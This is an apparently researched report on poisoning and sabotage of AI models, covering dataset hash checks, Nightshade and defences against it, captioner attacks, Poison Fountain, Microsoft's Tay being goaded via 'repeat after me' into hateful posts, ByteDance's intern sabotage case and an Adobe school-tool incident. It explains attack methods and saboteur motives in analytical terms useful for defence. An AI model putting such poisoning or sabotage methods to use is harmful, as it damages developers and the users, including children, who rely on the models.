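The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The option is off by default. The tool's PyPI page suggests it for people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also discards some good pictures.

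Checking pictures against their original hashes can exclude much of a dataset. In 2023, 2.9 million of CC3M's original 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Nearly all of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A developer who turned on the check to guard against this attack, which nobody had ever seen, would keep only about a third of the original dataset.

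Hashes also can't detect a swap that happened before someone calculated them. LAION calculated its hashes in March 2023, after it had collected the links. If it used freshly downloaded pictures, the hashes would match any pictures that had already been poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues list three datasets that came out after the first version of their paper and still had no hashes. *DataComp* (2023), a list of 12.8 billion links, includes hashes and cites the poisoning research as the reason. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoided the problem by storing the pictures instead of links, which they could do because they believe all the pictures are free of copyright.

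### Whether companies still train this way

Several well-known generators were trained on images collected from lists of links. According to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an account of a British court case, Stability AI trained the first two generations of Stable Diffusion and the later SDXL on parts of one such list, LAION-5B. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Google confirmed using LAION data for its first Imagen model.

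People still download from such lists. The AI laboratory of the South Korean company Naver did so for the model in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), which matches pictures with text and doesn't generate images. It found that 1.12 billion of 1.39 billion links worked. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a download from DataComp's links that was still under way in April 2026, when 76.1% of the addresses tried had returned a file. Neither example shows what the makers of today's leading commercial generators do.

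A California law, AB 2013, now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) says the summaries must cover 12 categories, including the sources of the data. But the law requires only high-level information, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A summary might name a dataset and the period of collection without revealing whether the company checked any hashes.

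Even a company that uses old links may be safer than the developers of early Stable Diffusion were. Split-view poisoning works only if the old caption stays with the new picture, but many developers now replace web captions with AI-written ones. If a company downloads the pictures before captioning them, a swapped-in meme will probably get an accurate caption.

One of the datasets that img2dataset can download is LAION-COCO, a list of 600 million links with AI-written captions. Because the captions were written before users download the images, an attacker who took over one of the domains could still put a hateful meme under a caption that an AI system had accurately written for a picture of a cat.

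## Artists and activists who poison training data: Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Artists can poison training data by altering their own pictures, without having to buy lapsed domains and replace pictures that other people posted. Nightshade, a free program that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024, makes changes to a picture that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it about what the subject looks like. It's the clearest known effort by members of the public to poison image generators.

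### Cars with the features of cows

Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's laboratory developed Nightshade after releasing Glaze, a tool that makes it harder for a model to copy an artist's style. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) went further and tried to spoil what a model learns about a whole subject, such as cars.

Nightshade exploits the step in training that compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers. Pictures that look alike usually produce similar grids, but not always. Nightshade can adjust the pixels in a picture of a car until its grid resembles one from a picture of a cow, while limiting the changes so that the picture still looks like a car.

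The caption is still "car", which matches what a person sees in the picture. But the model receives that word with a grid that has the features of a cow, and training links the two. In the example from the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the model learns that a car has four legs, a tail and a large black-and-white body. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that developers keep the compression component fixed while they train the rest of the model. Further training therefore doesn't correct the misleading grids.

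The poison only has to outweigh the accurate pictures of one concept, and Shan and colleagues note that there may be just a few thousand of those. In their tests, 500 to 1,000 ordinary pictures with false captions were enough to corrupt a concept. Nightshade needed fewer than 100 for SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. Its pictures are more effective partly because they all push the model towards the same wrong concept, whereas ordinary mislabelled photographs vary and their effects partly cancel out.

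The damage also spreads to related concepts, as it did from cats to dogs in the experiment with hateful memes. If people poison many concepts at once, the model can stop producing sensible pictures even for prompts that nobody targeted. Ding and colleagues call this "model implosion." To explain it, they treat words and visual features as two networks that training has to match, and prove that the matching becomes harder as the number of poisoned concepts rises. They conjecture that beyond some point no practical model can learn the match, so it learns a distorted average instead. Their experiments support this conjecture.

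An imploded model produces random, incoherent images. That could ruin a product, but a user who asked for a cat and got a smear of colours would probably think the software had broken. Ding and colleagues found that standard defences couldn't stop an implosion or repair it efficiently, and that the practical solution was to restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. A company with good backups would lose time and money, which is roughly what Nightshade's makers want.

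### A price on scraping

In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), the researchers said their goal was "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive. They complained that developers had ignored opt-out lists and that outsiders can't reliably identify which developers ignore them. Zhao told a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade was meant to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, reported that Shawn Shan, the paper's first author, hoped Nightshade would encourage companies to ask for consent.

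Nightshade could deter scraping without spoiling a single commercial model. If a company believes scraped art may be poisoned, it has to pay for screening, accept some risk or buy clean copies from people who can supply them. Nightshade succeeds if enough companies decide buying is cheaper. What a poisoned model draws doesn't matter much, as long as it is bad enough to worry the developer.

Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a playful suggestion by Karla Ortiz, an artist who later joined a lawsuit against Midjourney, Stability AI and other companies. She wanted a tool that would ensure "bananas would come out" when someone used her name in a prompt. A user who got bananas would understand that the artist objected, and nobody would be hurt, whereas a user who got a violent picture might have no idea who was angry or why.

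Nightshade is popular. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads in the first five days, and Fu later put the total at just under a million. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge gave a figure of almost nine million for Nightshade and Glaze combined. Most of those downloads were probably of Glaze, since University of Chicago Magazine credits it with almost seven million.

Downloads don't measure how many poisoned pictures are online. Some people may have processed a whole portfolio, while others may have given up after one attempt. According to the user guide, a 20-minute job can take five hours on a computer with too little memory. If one in a hundred of the million downloads led to ten altered pictures, there would be 100,000 of them. A concept can be corrupted with 100, but the altered pictures would cover many subjects, and any one developer would collect only some of them.

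It's unclear whether Nightshade has ever affected a commercial model. The published evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves, and a company that found a problem could restore an earlier version without telling anyone. Stanley Wu and colleagues, including several of Nightshade's creators, wrote in 2025 that poison designed around how one model compresses images is likely to have little effect on other models. Artists can tune their pictures to a public model, but not to one whose files the company keeps secret.

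### Taking the poison out

The tool's popularity also helps anyone who wants to defeat it. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public software to make poisoned pictures, then trained a model to recognise the traces the software leaves. Their system checks whether a picture is poisoned and, if so, estimates the pattern of changes and removes it so that a developer can use the picture for training.

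In tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. False alarms matter because developers collect so many pictures. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand clean pictures would flag a million in a billion. Laboratory tests can't guarantee no mistakes at that scale, but they suggest that screening for Nightshade could be practical.

Foerster and colleagues present their work as a warning to artists and hope it will lead to better protection. They share LightShed's code only on request and only for research, according to the project page. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes how general-purpose models that turn one picture into another can also defeat this kind of protection, so a developer may not need a specialised tool, and restricting the code may not help for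 long.

If a company finds a poisoned picture and throws it away, an artist who never wanted to be in the dataset gets what they wanted. But the company may instead remove the poison and train on the picture. The artist has then failed to keep the picture out, and has only given the company the extra work of cleaning it. That may be little work once someone has built a good detector.

When Nightshade's makers released the tool, they cautioned that companies would find ways around it and that it was unlikely to stay effective for long, MediaNama reports. Experts told Scientific American that they didn't consider such tools a lasting way to protect artists' livelihoods.

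### Fooling the captioner

AI-written captions correct crude mislabelling but don't stop Nightshade, because a captioning model still labels a car altered by Nightshade as "car", the caption the attack relies on. However, Nightshade has to match the compression of the model it targets. The pictures that Stanley Wu and colleagues altered to mislead captioning models don't have this limitation. One captioning model may supply captions for several image generators, so a single altered picture could affect all of them.

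When the researchers had a captioner's files, they made it give the wrong caption for about 72% of the pictures from one collection and 91% from another. The same pictures worked less than 1% of the time on captioners they weren't designed for. The team then designed new pictures to mislead eight public image-recognition models at once, and these worked much better on captioners the team hadn't tuned them for. They succeeded 81% of the time on one public captioner and 73% on another, but only 19% on a third, which recognises images in a different way.

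The new pictures fooled Google's commercial captioner 45% of the time and Microsoft's 42%. The paper's better-known figure of over 73% measures a later stage. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the pictures that had fooled the captioners, and counted how often it failed to draw the requested subject. It failed 73% of the time with the Google captions and 82% with the Microsoft ones, compared with about 9% for an untouched model. These tests used only four pairs of concepts, which the researchers chose because they had worked best in earlier experiments.

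An artist can realistically discard the failures, since anyone can pay for the captioning services. The researchers needed about five queries per picture to check whether the poison worked, and 1,000 captions cost $0.60 from Microsoft and $1.50 from Google. But an artist can't be sure which captioner a company uses, or whether it will change before the next round of training.

The experiments also used a larger share of poisoned training data than artists could hope to achieve. When the team poisoned 25 concepts at once, with 25 pictures for each, the model failed to draw the right subject 58% of the time. The failure rate rose to 82% with 50 pictures per concept and 95% with 125. At 125 per concept, 3,125 of the 12,500 training pictures were poisoned, or a quarter of the total. When the researchers trained a model from scratch, poison made up about 2.5% of roughly 500,000 pictures. The same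 share of a billion-picture dataset would be 25 million poisoned pictures.

One defence is for the developer to compress each picture as a JPEG before captioning it. This stopped the basic attack completely, but when the researchers redesigned their pictures to survive compression, the captioner got 89% of them wrong. Another defence compared each caption with its picture and discarded poor matches. It caught all the original poison and also discarded 5% of the good data, but it caught only 6% of the redesigned poison. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how each defence worked, which few artists would.

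One defence did work: using a separate image model to clean every picture before captioning cut the captioner's mistakes to 1.7%. But the cleaning also blurred away so much detail that the captions got worse, and the usual quality filter would then have discarded more than a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on a single graphics card. If companies had to do this for everything they scraped, artists would have achieved their aim of making scraping expensive, even if no poison reached a model.

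After the researchers disclosed the weakness, Microsoft replied that their work had no security impact. The team published the code for its basic attacks and said it planned a version for artists, called Hemlock.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a project with a much more hostile aim. The group asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned training data. "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," the group says in a statement on its website, quoted by Futurism. It calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has become a prominent critic of it.

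Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies, according to an anonymous source who spoke to the technology news site The Register. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes that report, adds that the source works for a big technology company involved in the AI boom. A paper published the previous October inspired the project by finding that a few malicious documents could be enough to make a model worse. If the source is telling the truth, some of the people who build these systems want to damage them. They don't need their jobs to do this, because the project reaches the training data through the public web.

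Poison Fountain's material is computer code with logical errors and other bugs, intended to make language models trained on it write worse programs. Faulty code wouldn't make an image generator draw anything disturbing, so Poison Fountain is relevant here only for its motive and methods.

There's little evidence of any effect. When atomic128 presented the project on a technology forum in *Poison Fountain*, one commenter objected that such plans assume AI researchers will do nothing about bad data, and pointed out that new models were significantly better at writing code than older ones despite all the rubbish already on the web. Futurism was also unsure whether many sites would join in or whether companies would filter the material out.

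*Discourse Poison Fountain* makes it easier for forum owners to take part in Poison Fountain. It is a plugin for Discourse, a popular program for running online forums, and its developer isn't affiliated with the project. By default, the plugin adds the poisoned pages to the forum's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, so only crawlers that ignore the file will collect the poison. The plugin can also refuse anything from the project that isn't text. Forum owners might well want this, because anything the project supplied would appear on their sites.

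### Civil disobedience or vandalism

Supporters of poisoning can defend it as a kind of civil disobedience. Companies have trained on artists' work without asking, and artists have no way to check whether a company has respected a request to stop. Lawsuits take years. With Nightshade, an artist changes only their own pictures, and the poison affects only developers who copy them. A company can avoid the risk by asking the artist for permission and a clean file.

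The comparison isn't perfect, because civil disobedience is usually open. A protester who blocks a road does so in public and often expects to be arrested. The Nightshade guide generally advises artists not to mark their altered pictures, since a company could then identify and remove them. But the protest as a whole is public, because Nightshade's makers have published their method under their own names and openly explained their aims.

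Using Nightshade may also be legal. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some people compare it to illegal hacking. Unlike a hacker, the artist doesn't break into anyone's computer, but posts a picture on their own page and waits for a company to take it. But the artist does alter the picture to damage whatever the company makes from it, and a court might consider that intention important, particularly if the damage was serious.

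A stronger objection is that poisoning also harms bystanders. The people who use a poisoned generator didn't scrape anything, and some of them may be artists too. Small developers and academics also train on public pictures, and they may find it harder than a large company to pay for licences or cleaning. A campaign against the largest companies could therefore give them an advantage over everyone else. These harms are real, but small if the generator just occasionally draws a car with a tail.

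The objection is stronger against Poison Fountain. TechRadar argues that adding false information to AI systems would worsen the misinformation and mistakes that critics already complain about. Someone who used a poisoned model to write software could introduce bugs into a product that other people depend on. The project also sounds more like sabotage than protest, because it makes no demand that a company could meet. Its anonymous source told The Register that there was no way to stop the technology and that "what's left is weapons", whereas Nightshade's makers want developers to ask for consent.

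### Why activists might avoid disturbing pictures

Neither project asks its supporters to upload gore or pornography under innocent captions. Nightshade's guide tells users to identify what their picture shows, but it includes no step for choosing what a poisoned model should draw instead. Leaving out this choice has a practical benefit, because pictures by thousands of strangers will have more effect if they all push "car" towards the same thing. It also means that an artist with a grudge can't use the standard program to make a model draw corpses instead of cars. Other activists may have called for disturbing images on a forum or in a private chat.

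A campaign that wants to make scraping expensive could have a reason to make image generators produce disturbing content, because one scandal might help it more than a million subtly altered drawings. Most users who saw a car with legs would take it for a glitch, laugh and try again. If a generator answered a child's request for a kitten with a picture of a mutilated animal, a newspaper might report it, and the company might have to withdraw the product and inspect its data. That would cost far more than Nightshade has been shown to cost any company.

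A gory picture captioned "kitten" would hurt people long before it affected a model. It would have to be on a public web page for crawlers to find, and a child might come across it there through an image search. It would harm the company only if the company collected the picture, accepted the caption and trained on it.

An openly disturbing upload is also unlikely to work, because AI-written captions and filters for explicit pictures make it one of the easiest kinds of poison to catch. The person who posted it could face legal trouble, depending on the picture and the country. Most websites that host art would delete it and might close the account, which is a serious penalty for someone who finds clients there.

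In principle, an activist could avoid some of these problems by hiding the disturbing content from people who see the image online, as Nightshade hides a cow in a picture of a car. But the activist would need the skill to alter Nightshade, and would lose the help of everyone using the standard version. Other artists would have to be persuaded to hide violent or sexual material in their own portfolios, and few would want their names attached to that if the plan became public.

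They would also risk losing public sympathy. The artists' case is easy to understand while they are the ones whose work a company took without asking. Brown Political Review portrays Zhao as a vigilante who wants to "tip the balance" between freelance artists and large companies, a figure many readers will find appealing. If an artist's poison showed pornography to a child, the company would look like the victim. It could use the incident to argue for laws against all such tools, including the harmless ones.

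These considerations would matter less to someone acting alone or using a popular cause as cover. The hacking group NullBulge, for instance, said it was defending artists while it spread malware. These concerns might also matter little to people who see AI as a threat to humanity and think they are fighting a war. Yet even Poison Fountain, which talks about weapons, chose faulty code. That is probably a better way to make AI less useful than producing disturbing images, because a programmer might rely on bad code for months before noticing a problem, while a user who asked for a kitten and got gore could complain within minutes.

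## Sabotage of commercial AI: Microsoft's Tay and the ByteDance intern

Nightshade and Poison Fountain are meant to make scraping expensive or AI less capable. A saboteur would instead want one company's product to disgrace it in public. Two real events come close. In 2016, strangers on Twitter with no access to Microsoft's code got its chatbot Tay to post racist abuse within a day of its launch. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of its models. The intern had inside access but reportedly caused only failed training runs.

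### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 as a Twitter account that anyone could talk to. It was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and wrote like a teenage girl. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. The company already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and wanted to see whether the idea would work in a very different culture.

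Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had added filters, run studies with varied groups of users and tested Tay under many conditions. Tay gave safe, prewritten answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the police killing of Eric Garner. But sources at the company told BuzzFeed News for *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against organised abuse. Microsoft had apparently overlooked the possibility that users would work together to make Tay offensive.

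Within hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and praising Hitler. In its first statement, quoted in Fortune (2016), Microsoft said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and that it was "making some adjustments". Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

Lee apologised the next day. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability he didn't describe, and he accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It posted about drugs, then got stuck repeating one message to its more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it down again. The company replaced it with another chatbot, Zo, that December.

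### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Much of the abuse didn't require Tay to learn anything. Walker (2016), writing for the magazine Reason, explained that if a user typed "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. People from internet message boards soon discovered this and fed Tay the most offensive things they could think of. Walker blamed poor programming, although outsiders never established whether Microsoft had built in the command or Tay had picked it up. Either way, Tay was only repeating what the user typed, which resembles a jailbreak more than poisoning because the person who wanted the offensive output also asked for it.

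Tay produced some of the abuse without this command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up and added a clapping emoji. This is closer to how a poisoned model behaves, since the question didn't ask for anything offensive. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as parroting users at first and later producing racially charged remarks of its own. Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from users and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

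It's still unclear whether users taught Tay to deny the Holocaust. The idea could have come from the public data Microsoft used before the launch, or "It was made up" could have been a stock answer to any question about whether something really happened. Finding out would have required asking Tay the same question before and after the trolls arrived, or studying Microsoft's records of how it changed during the day. The researchers who taught a model to draw hateful memes for "cat" could compare its behavior before and after because they had kept an untouched copy.

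Tay also didn't generate pictures from written requests. It could turn a photo into a meme by adding a caption, which may be why Lee apologised for "words and images", but the user had to supply the photo. So Tay isn't a documented case of someone poisoning an image generator, and it may not be a case of poisoning at all. But it shows that plenty of people will make a company's AI offensive if it's easy and fun.

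### Why an image generator is less fun to poison

Anyone with a Twitter account could join the attack on Tay. It replied immediately, so a user whose first attempt failed could quickly try another or copy one that had worked for someone else. The worst replies appeared publicly on an account known to be Microsoft's.

Anyone can type a prompt into an image generator that finished training months ago, but that doesn't affect what other people see. To change what they see, a troll would have to put pictures on the web and hope that a company used them to train its next model.

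The troll would also get no feedback. If the new model came out a year later and drew ordinary cats, the troll wouldn't know why the attack had failed. That would make it hard to improve the attack, and even harder to keep a crowd interested. People joined in against Tay partly because they could see the attack working.

Most generators show a picture only to the person who requested it, so the audience is smaller too. Some services publish their users' pictures, but a troll who wants to exploit a public gallery can start looking today for a prompt that gets past the filters.

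A company could recreate some of Tay's weaknesses by training its generator on feedback from users. A group could agree to give hateful pictures high ratings. If the company retrained the model every night without checking the ratings, the group might see results within days. If it retrained only every several months and had a person look at the data, the same campaign would be slow and would probably fail.

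### How much Tay hurt Microsoft

For a saboteur, the most encouraging thing about Tay may be that Microsoft got much of the blame even though the attack happened in public. Anyone could look up the tweets in which users told Tay what to say. Yet BuzzFeed News reported that many people were asking, rightly in its view, why Microsoft had released Tay without filters for hate speech. A saboteur therefore doesn't have to hide the attack to make the company look careless.

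But the lasting damage was probably modest. Tay was a free experiment, so Microsoft lost no paying customers by withdrawing it. Hours after Tay's second failure, the company announced a plan to build much of its future software around conversations with bots. A small business whose only product is an image generator might not recover so easily, particularly if it sells to schools.

It's also doubtful that most of the people who attacked Tay cared about damaging Microsoft. A company spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's commenting skills, but that doesn't explain why they did it. A teenager who wanted to make a chatbot swear and a competitor who wanted to ruin the launch could have typed the same messages.

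### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, people on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted something like a virus in ByteDance's AI training system. Fortune (2024) reported claims of up to $10 million in damage. Other posts said the attack had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. ByteDance said these figures were seriously exaggerated. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*, the company confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project in its commercial technology team. It said the interference hadn't affected its formal commercial projects, online business or large models. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August.

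ByteDance gave its staff more details in a notice on 5 November. It accused the former intern of writing and altering code to attack the project's training in June and July 2024, out of resentment at how the team shared its resources. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (July 2026), an article from 凤凰网科技, the technology section of the Chinese news site ifeng, describes the notice.

The intern was Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University who had worked at ByteDance since 2021. TechNode (2024) reported that the company sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. People at ByteDance told 凤凰网科技 that the company sued because Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern. Tian says he never blamed anyone else.

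Tian does admit to some interference. He gave his version on a podcast in October 2026, and *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares it with the accounts of ByteDance and his former colleagues. Tian said that another intern had been taking too much computing power and shutting down other people's programs, and that their manager had failed to stop it. In response, he stopped or froze that intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He called this a naive sort of justice and accepted that it was wrong. He denied being short of computing power himself or touching anyone else's experiments.

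A group of former colleagues responded with a much more serious account. They allege that the tampering lasted from March until the end of July and affected two projects, the larger of which was a team effort from the start. At first, its training broke down every day or two, and later it could barely run for two or three hours. During the worst months, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. His colleagues say Tian attended the meetings about the faults, so he knew what they planned to check next.

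According to the colleagues, the team found suspicious code on one machine on 30 July, and login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had been studying the code. The next day, someone found files in his personal folder that seemed to match the faults.

凤凰网科技 looked into three people who had signed this account and found that two were joint first authors on the larger project's paper. They were evidently in a position to know what happened, but their own work had suffered, and no court is known to have endorsed their allegations.

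### A language model or an image generator

Early reports differed on what the intern had attacked. Insurance Journal (2024), citing the state-owned newspaper Legal Weekly, said it was ByteDance's infrastructure for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* reported that the company's large language models were unaffected.

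Later evidence strongly suggests that the targets were models that generate images and video. The former colleagues identify the two projects as LlamaGen, which generated images from text, and Goku, which generated video. Tian's research was in the same field. In December 2024, a paper on image generation with Tian as lead author won a major prize at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and TechNode (2024) noted that ByteDance's commercial technology department had worked on it.

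The confusion may have come from translation. Chinese reports used a phrase meaning "large model", which can refer to a language model or another big AI system. ByteDance used the same phrase when it listed what the intern hadn't affected, so it was probably distinguishing the research project from its main commercial models.

If the colleagues are right, someone with access to an image generator's training deliberately interfered with it, which makes this case much closer to the cat experiment than it seemed from the early headlines. But nobody has accused Tian of making a model produce disturbing pictures.

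### What the court decided

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equalled his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the wages may be part of that sum rather than an extra penalty.

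The court hadn't published the ruling when 字母榜 wrote about it, so it's hard to tell which version of events the judges accepted. Stopping a colleague's programs five times could be a breach of contract, and so could sabotaging two projects for months. The low award might mean that the court doubted the scale of the damage, or only that ByteDance had trouble proving its cost.

### Why an insider might prefer a broken model

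Someone inside a training team can have the same control over both the data and the training that the attacker had in the cat experiment. Yet all the accounts of the ByteDance case describe programs that stopped, froze or gave bad results. The alleged motive largely explains this. An intern who resents another project for using too many GPUs can hurt it directly by making it fail. Making it draw hateful cartoons would be an oddly indirect way to do that, and probably only the colleagues testing the model would see them.

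Breakdowns are also less suspicious. Training large models often fails for innocent reasons, such as faulty hardware, and the former colleagues argue that the tampering was meant to look like such a failure. They say that in March, LlamaGen had a problem with the ready-made component it used to read prompts. Its developers downloaded a fresh copy, which fixed the problem, but nobody found the cause. They concluded only months later that Tian had altered the file. If a model had started drawing antisemitic caricatures, the team would surely have asked more questions.

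The colleagues also allege that Tian let coworkers test PixArt, a model anyone could download, while presenting it as his own team's new image generator. To hide the resemblance, the software allegedly added the word "City" to every prompt. Testers had noticed the outlines of city buildings in the backgrounds of their pictures and couldn't work out why. Tian and ByteDance hadn't responded to this allegation when 凤凰网科技 reported it.

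If the story is true, professional developers of image generators kept seeing something they hadn't asked for and didn't find the cause, which had nothing to do with training. An insider who wanted to embarrass a company could use the same trick with a nastier word, though the company could fix the problem by correcting the software, without retraining the model.

An insider with a grudge against the company, not just against a colleague, might still choose to poison a model. A research model would be a poor target, because it might never reach the public or might go through several more rounds of training first. The person best placed to do it would work on the final fine-tuning of a product, know which prompts the testers use, and perhaps plan to leave before the launch. We can learn little about such a person from the ByteDance case, because the alleged grudge there was about resources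 within a team.

The risk of being caught would deter many insiders. Once the ByteDance team had found the suspicious code, it took them about a day to connect it to Tian, although by the colleagues' account the faults had gone on for months. He lost his position and faced a claim for more money than most students will ever have. Even so, by October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company, valuing it at $200 million. But he also had a prize-winning paper, and an ordinary engineer with the same accusation on record would probably find it much harder to get another job.

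### What a rival company would gain

A rival company could have a commercial motive for sabotage, without any personal grudge. If a competitor's generator started producing disturbing pictures, some customers would leave and its next launch might slip by months. The rival would benefit most if there were only two serious suppliers and a large customer was about to choose between them. In a crowded market, the customers who left might go to any of a dozen other companies, so the rival would take all of the risk for a small share of the benefit.

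No one has shown that either the Tay or the ByteDance case involved an attack by a competitor. The OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes a court case between two companies over an image model, but the offence was copying. A Beijing court ruled that one company had unlawfully used the structure and parameters of the other's model for a feature that turned pictures into comics, and treated this as unfair competition.

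Copying a competitor's model makes more commercial sense than poisoning it, because copying gives a company a product it can sell. Poisoning causes the competitor a temporary problem at best, and one that could be over in a day if the competitor has kept a clean earlier version.

The rival would also need a way to tamper with its competitor's training. It could pay an employee of the other company, but the employee might later confess or demand more money. It could post poisoned pictures on the web, but it couldn't be sure that its competitor would use them, and other companies might train on them too. The rival would know where it had posted the pictures and could leave those out of its own training data, but copies might spread to other websites and end up in its data anyway.

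Exposure would damage the company far more than an ordinary marketing scandal. It could face lawsuits from its competitor and from customers who had seen the pictures, and possibly a criminal investigation. Its own customers would have reason to wonder what else it had tampered with. Even if nobody found out, the plan could backfire, because a parent who has seen one image generator show a child something horrible may decide to avoid all of them, including the company's own.

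These risks might not deter a failing company, or a single manager whose bonus depended on beating a competitor. But even they might prefer to make the competitor's pictures slightly worse, because customers could gradually leave without anyone suspecting a crime.

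## Sexualised images from a school art tool

In December 2025, a fourth grader in Los Angeles asked the school design software her teacher had provided to draw a character from a children's book, and it produced sexualised pictures of women. There is no public evidence of an attacker. But the incident closely resembles what people fear a poisoner might do to a children's product, because an innocent request produced images unsuitable for a child.

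### Homework about Pippi Longstocking

The girl's class at Delevan Drive Elementary School had to write a book report about Pippi Longstocking, the heroine of a series of Swedish children's books, and make a cover for it. According to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*, the children could either draw the cover or use AI. The girl used Adobe Express for Education, a free version of Adobe's design software for schools. She described Pippi as "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out", and the software produced images of women in lingerie and bikinis.

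Her father, Jody Hughes, contacted other parents, who said they got similar results on their own school-issued laptops. Julie, a parent in the same school district, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that these parents had used the same prompt as the girl and that the result wasn't "a one-off" (*California Kids Served X-Rated Images From Supposedly Safe AI Tool*).

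"X-rated" seems to be an exaggeration. The article itself describes a set of four pictures of a woman. Three show her in a short, tight skirt and long stockings, and one shows her in what looked like lingerie. Those are still bad pictures to give a nine-year-old. Neither account gives the number of parents who tried the prompt or how often they got ordinary pictures.

The parents' tests suggest that the first result wasn't a rare accident, but they can't show what caused it. Everyone was using the same online service, so every laptop would have given similar results whether the model had been poisoned, had learned a bad association without tampering, or had a weak filter.

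The pictures were also more closely related to the request than a hateful meme is to a cat, because the girl had asked for long stockings and the women were wearing them. This makes the pictures easier to explain without sabotage, but doesn't rule it out.

### What Adobe explained

Charlie Miller, Adobe's vice president of education, told CalMatters that the company made changes to address the problem within 24 hours of hearing about it. He didn't answer questions about how Adobe had vetted the tool before schools used it. Adobe doesn't appear to have said publicly why the software produced the pictures or what the company changed.

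Amy Eguchi, who teaches computer science education at the University of California, San Diego, told the Daily Caller News Foundation she guessed that the prompt was too vague and that the girl probably hadn't mentioned the picture was for fourth graders. Julie objected that this blamed a nine-year-old for an innocent request.

Julie's objection is strong because Adobe had marketed the software for this kind of work. When Adobe (2024) announced new features for schools, it described the AI as "designed to be safe for the classroom" and said it filtered both prompts and results. It also suggested that students use the software to make posters for book reports. A more detailed prompt might have produced a better picture, but a product for young children has to handle the prompts they write.

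It's also unclear whether the problem was new. CalMatters describes the AI as recently added, but Adobe's 2024 announcement listed image generation among the features for schools. Results from the same prompt a year earlier would show whether the software's behaviour had changed, though an ordinary update could also have caused any change.

### How the story spread

Within days, a parents' group called Schools Beyond Screens told the Los Angeles school board that it opposed any further use of the software. Parents called the affair "Pippigate". A spokesperson for the district said the pictures didn't meet its standards and that it was working with Adobe on the problem.

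The pictures also appeared on Instagram, and a blog critical of AI wrote about them in early December. By January they had reached a blogger who writes about technology in Welsh schools, some of which use the same software. In *Inappropriate Adobe Express AI Image Output* (2026), the blogger recalls an earlier conversation with a primary school staff member. He had worried that innocent prompts might produce unsuitable pictures, but was afraid to test the tool properly in case it got his account locked.

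That fear could help a real poisoner. Teachers are best placed to think of the prompts children will use, but some may avoid trying any that could produce a bad result, so a child could be the first to discover the problem.

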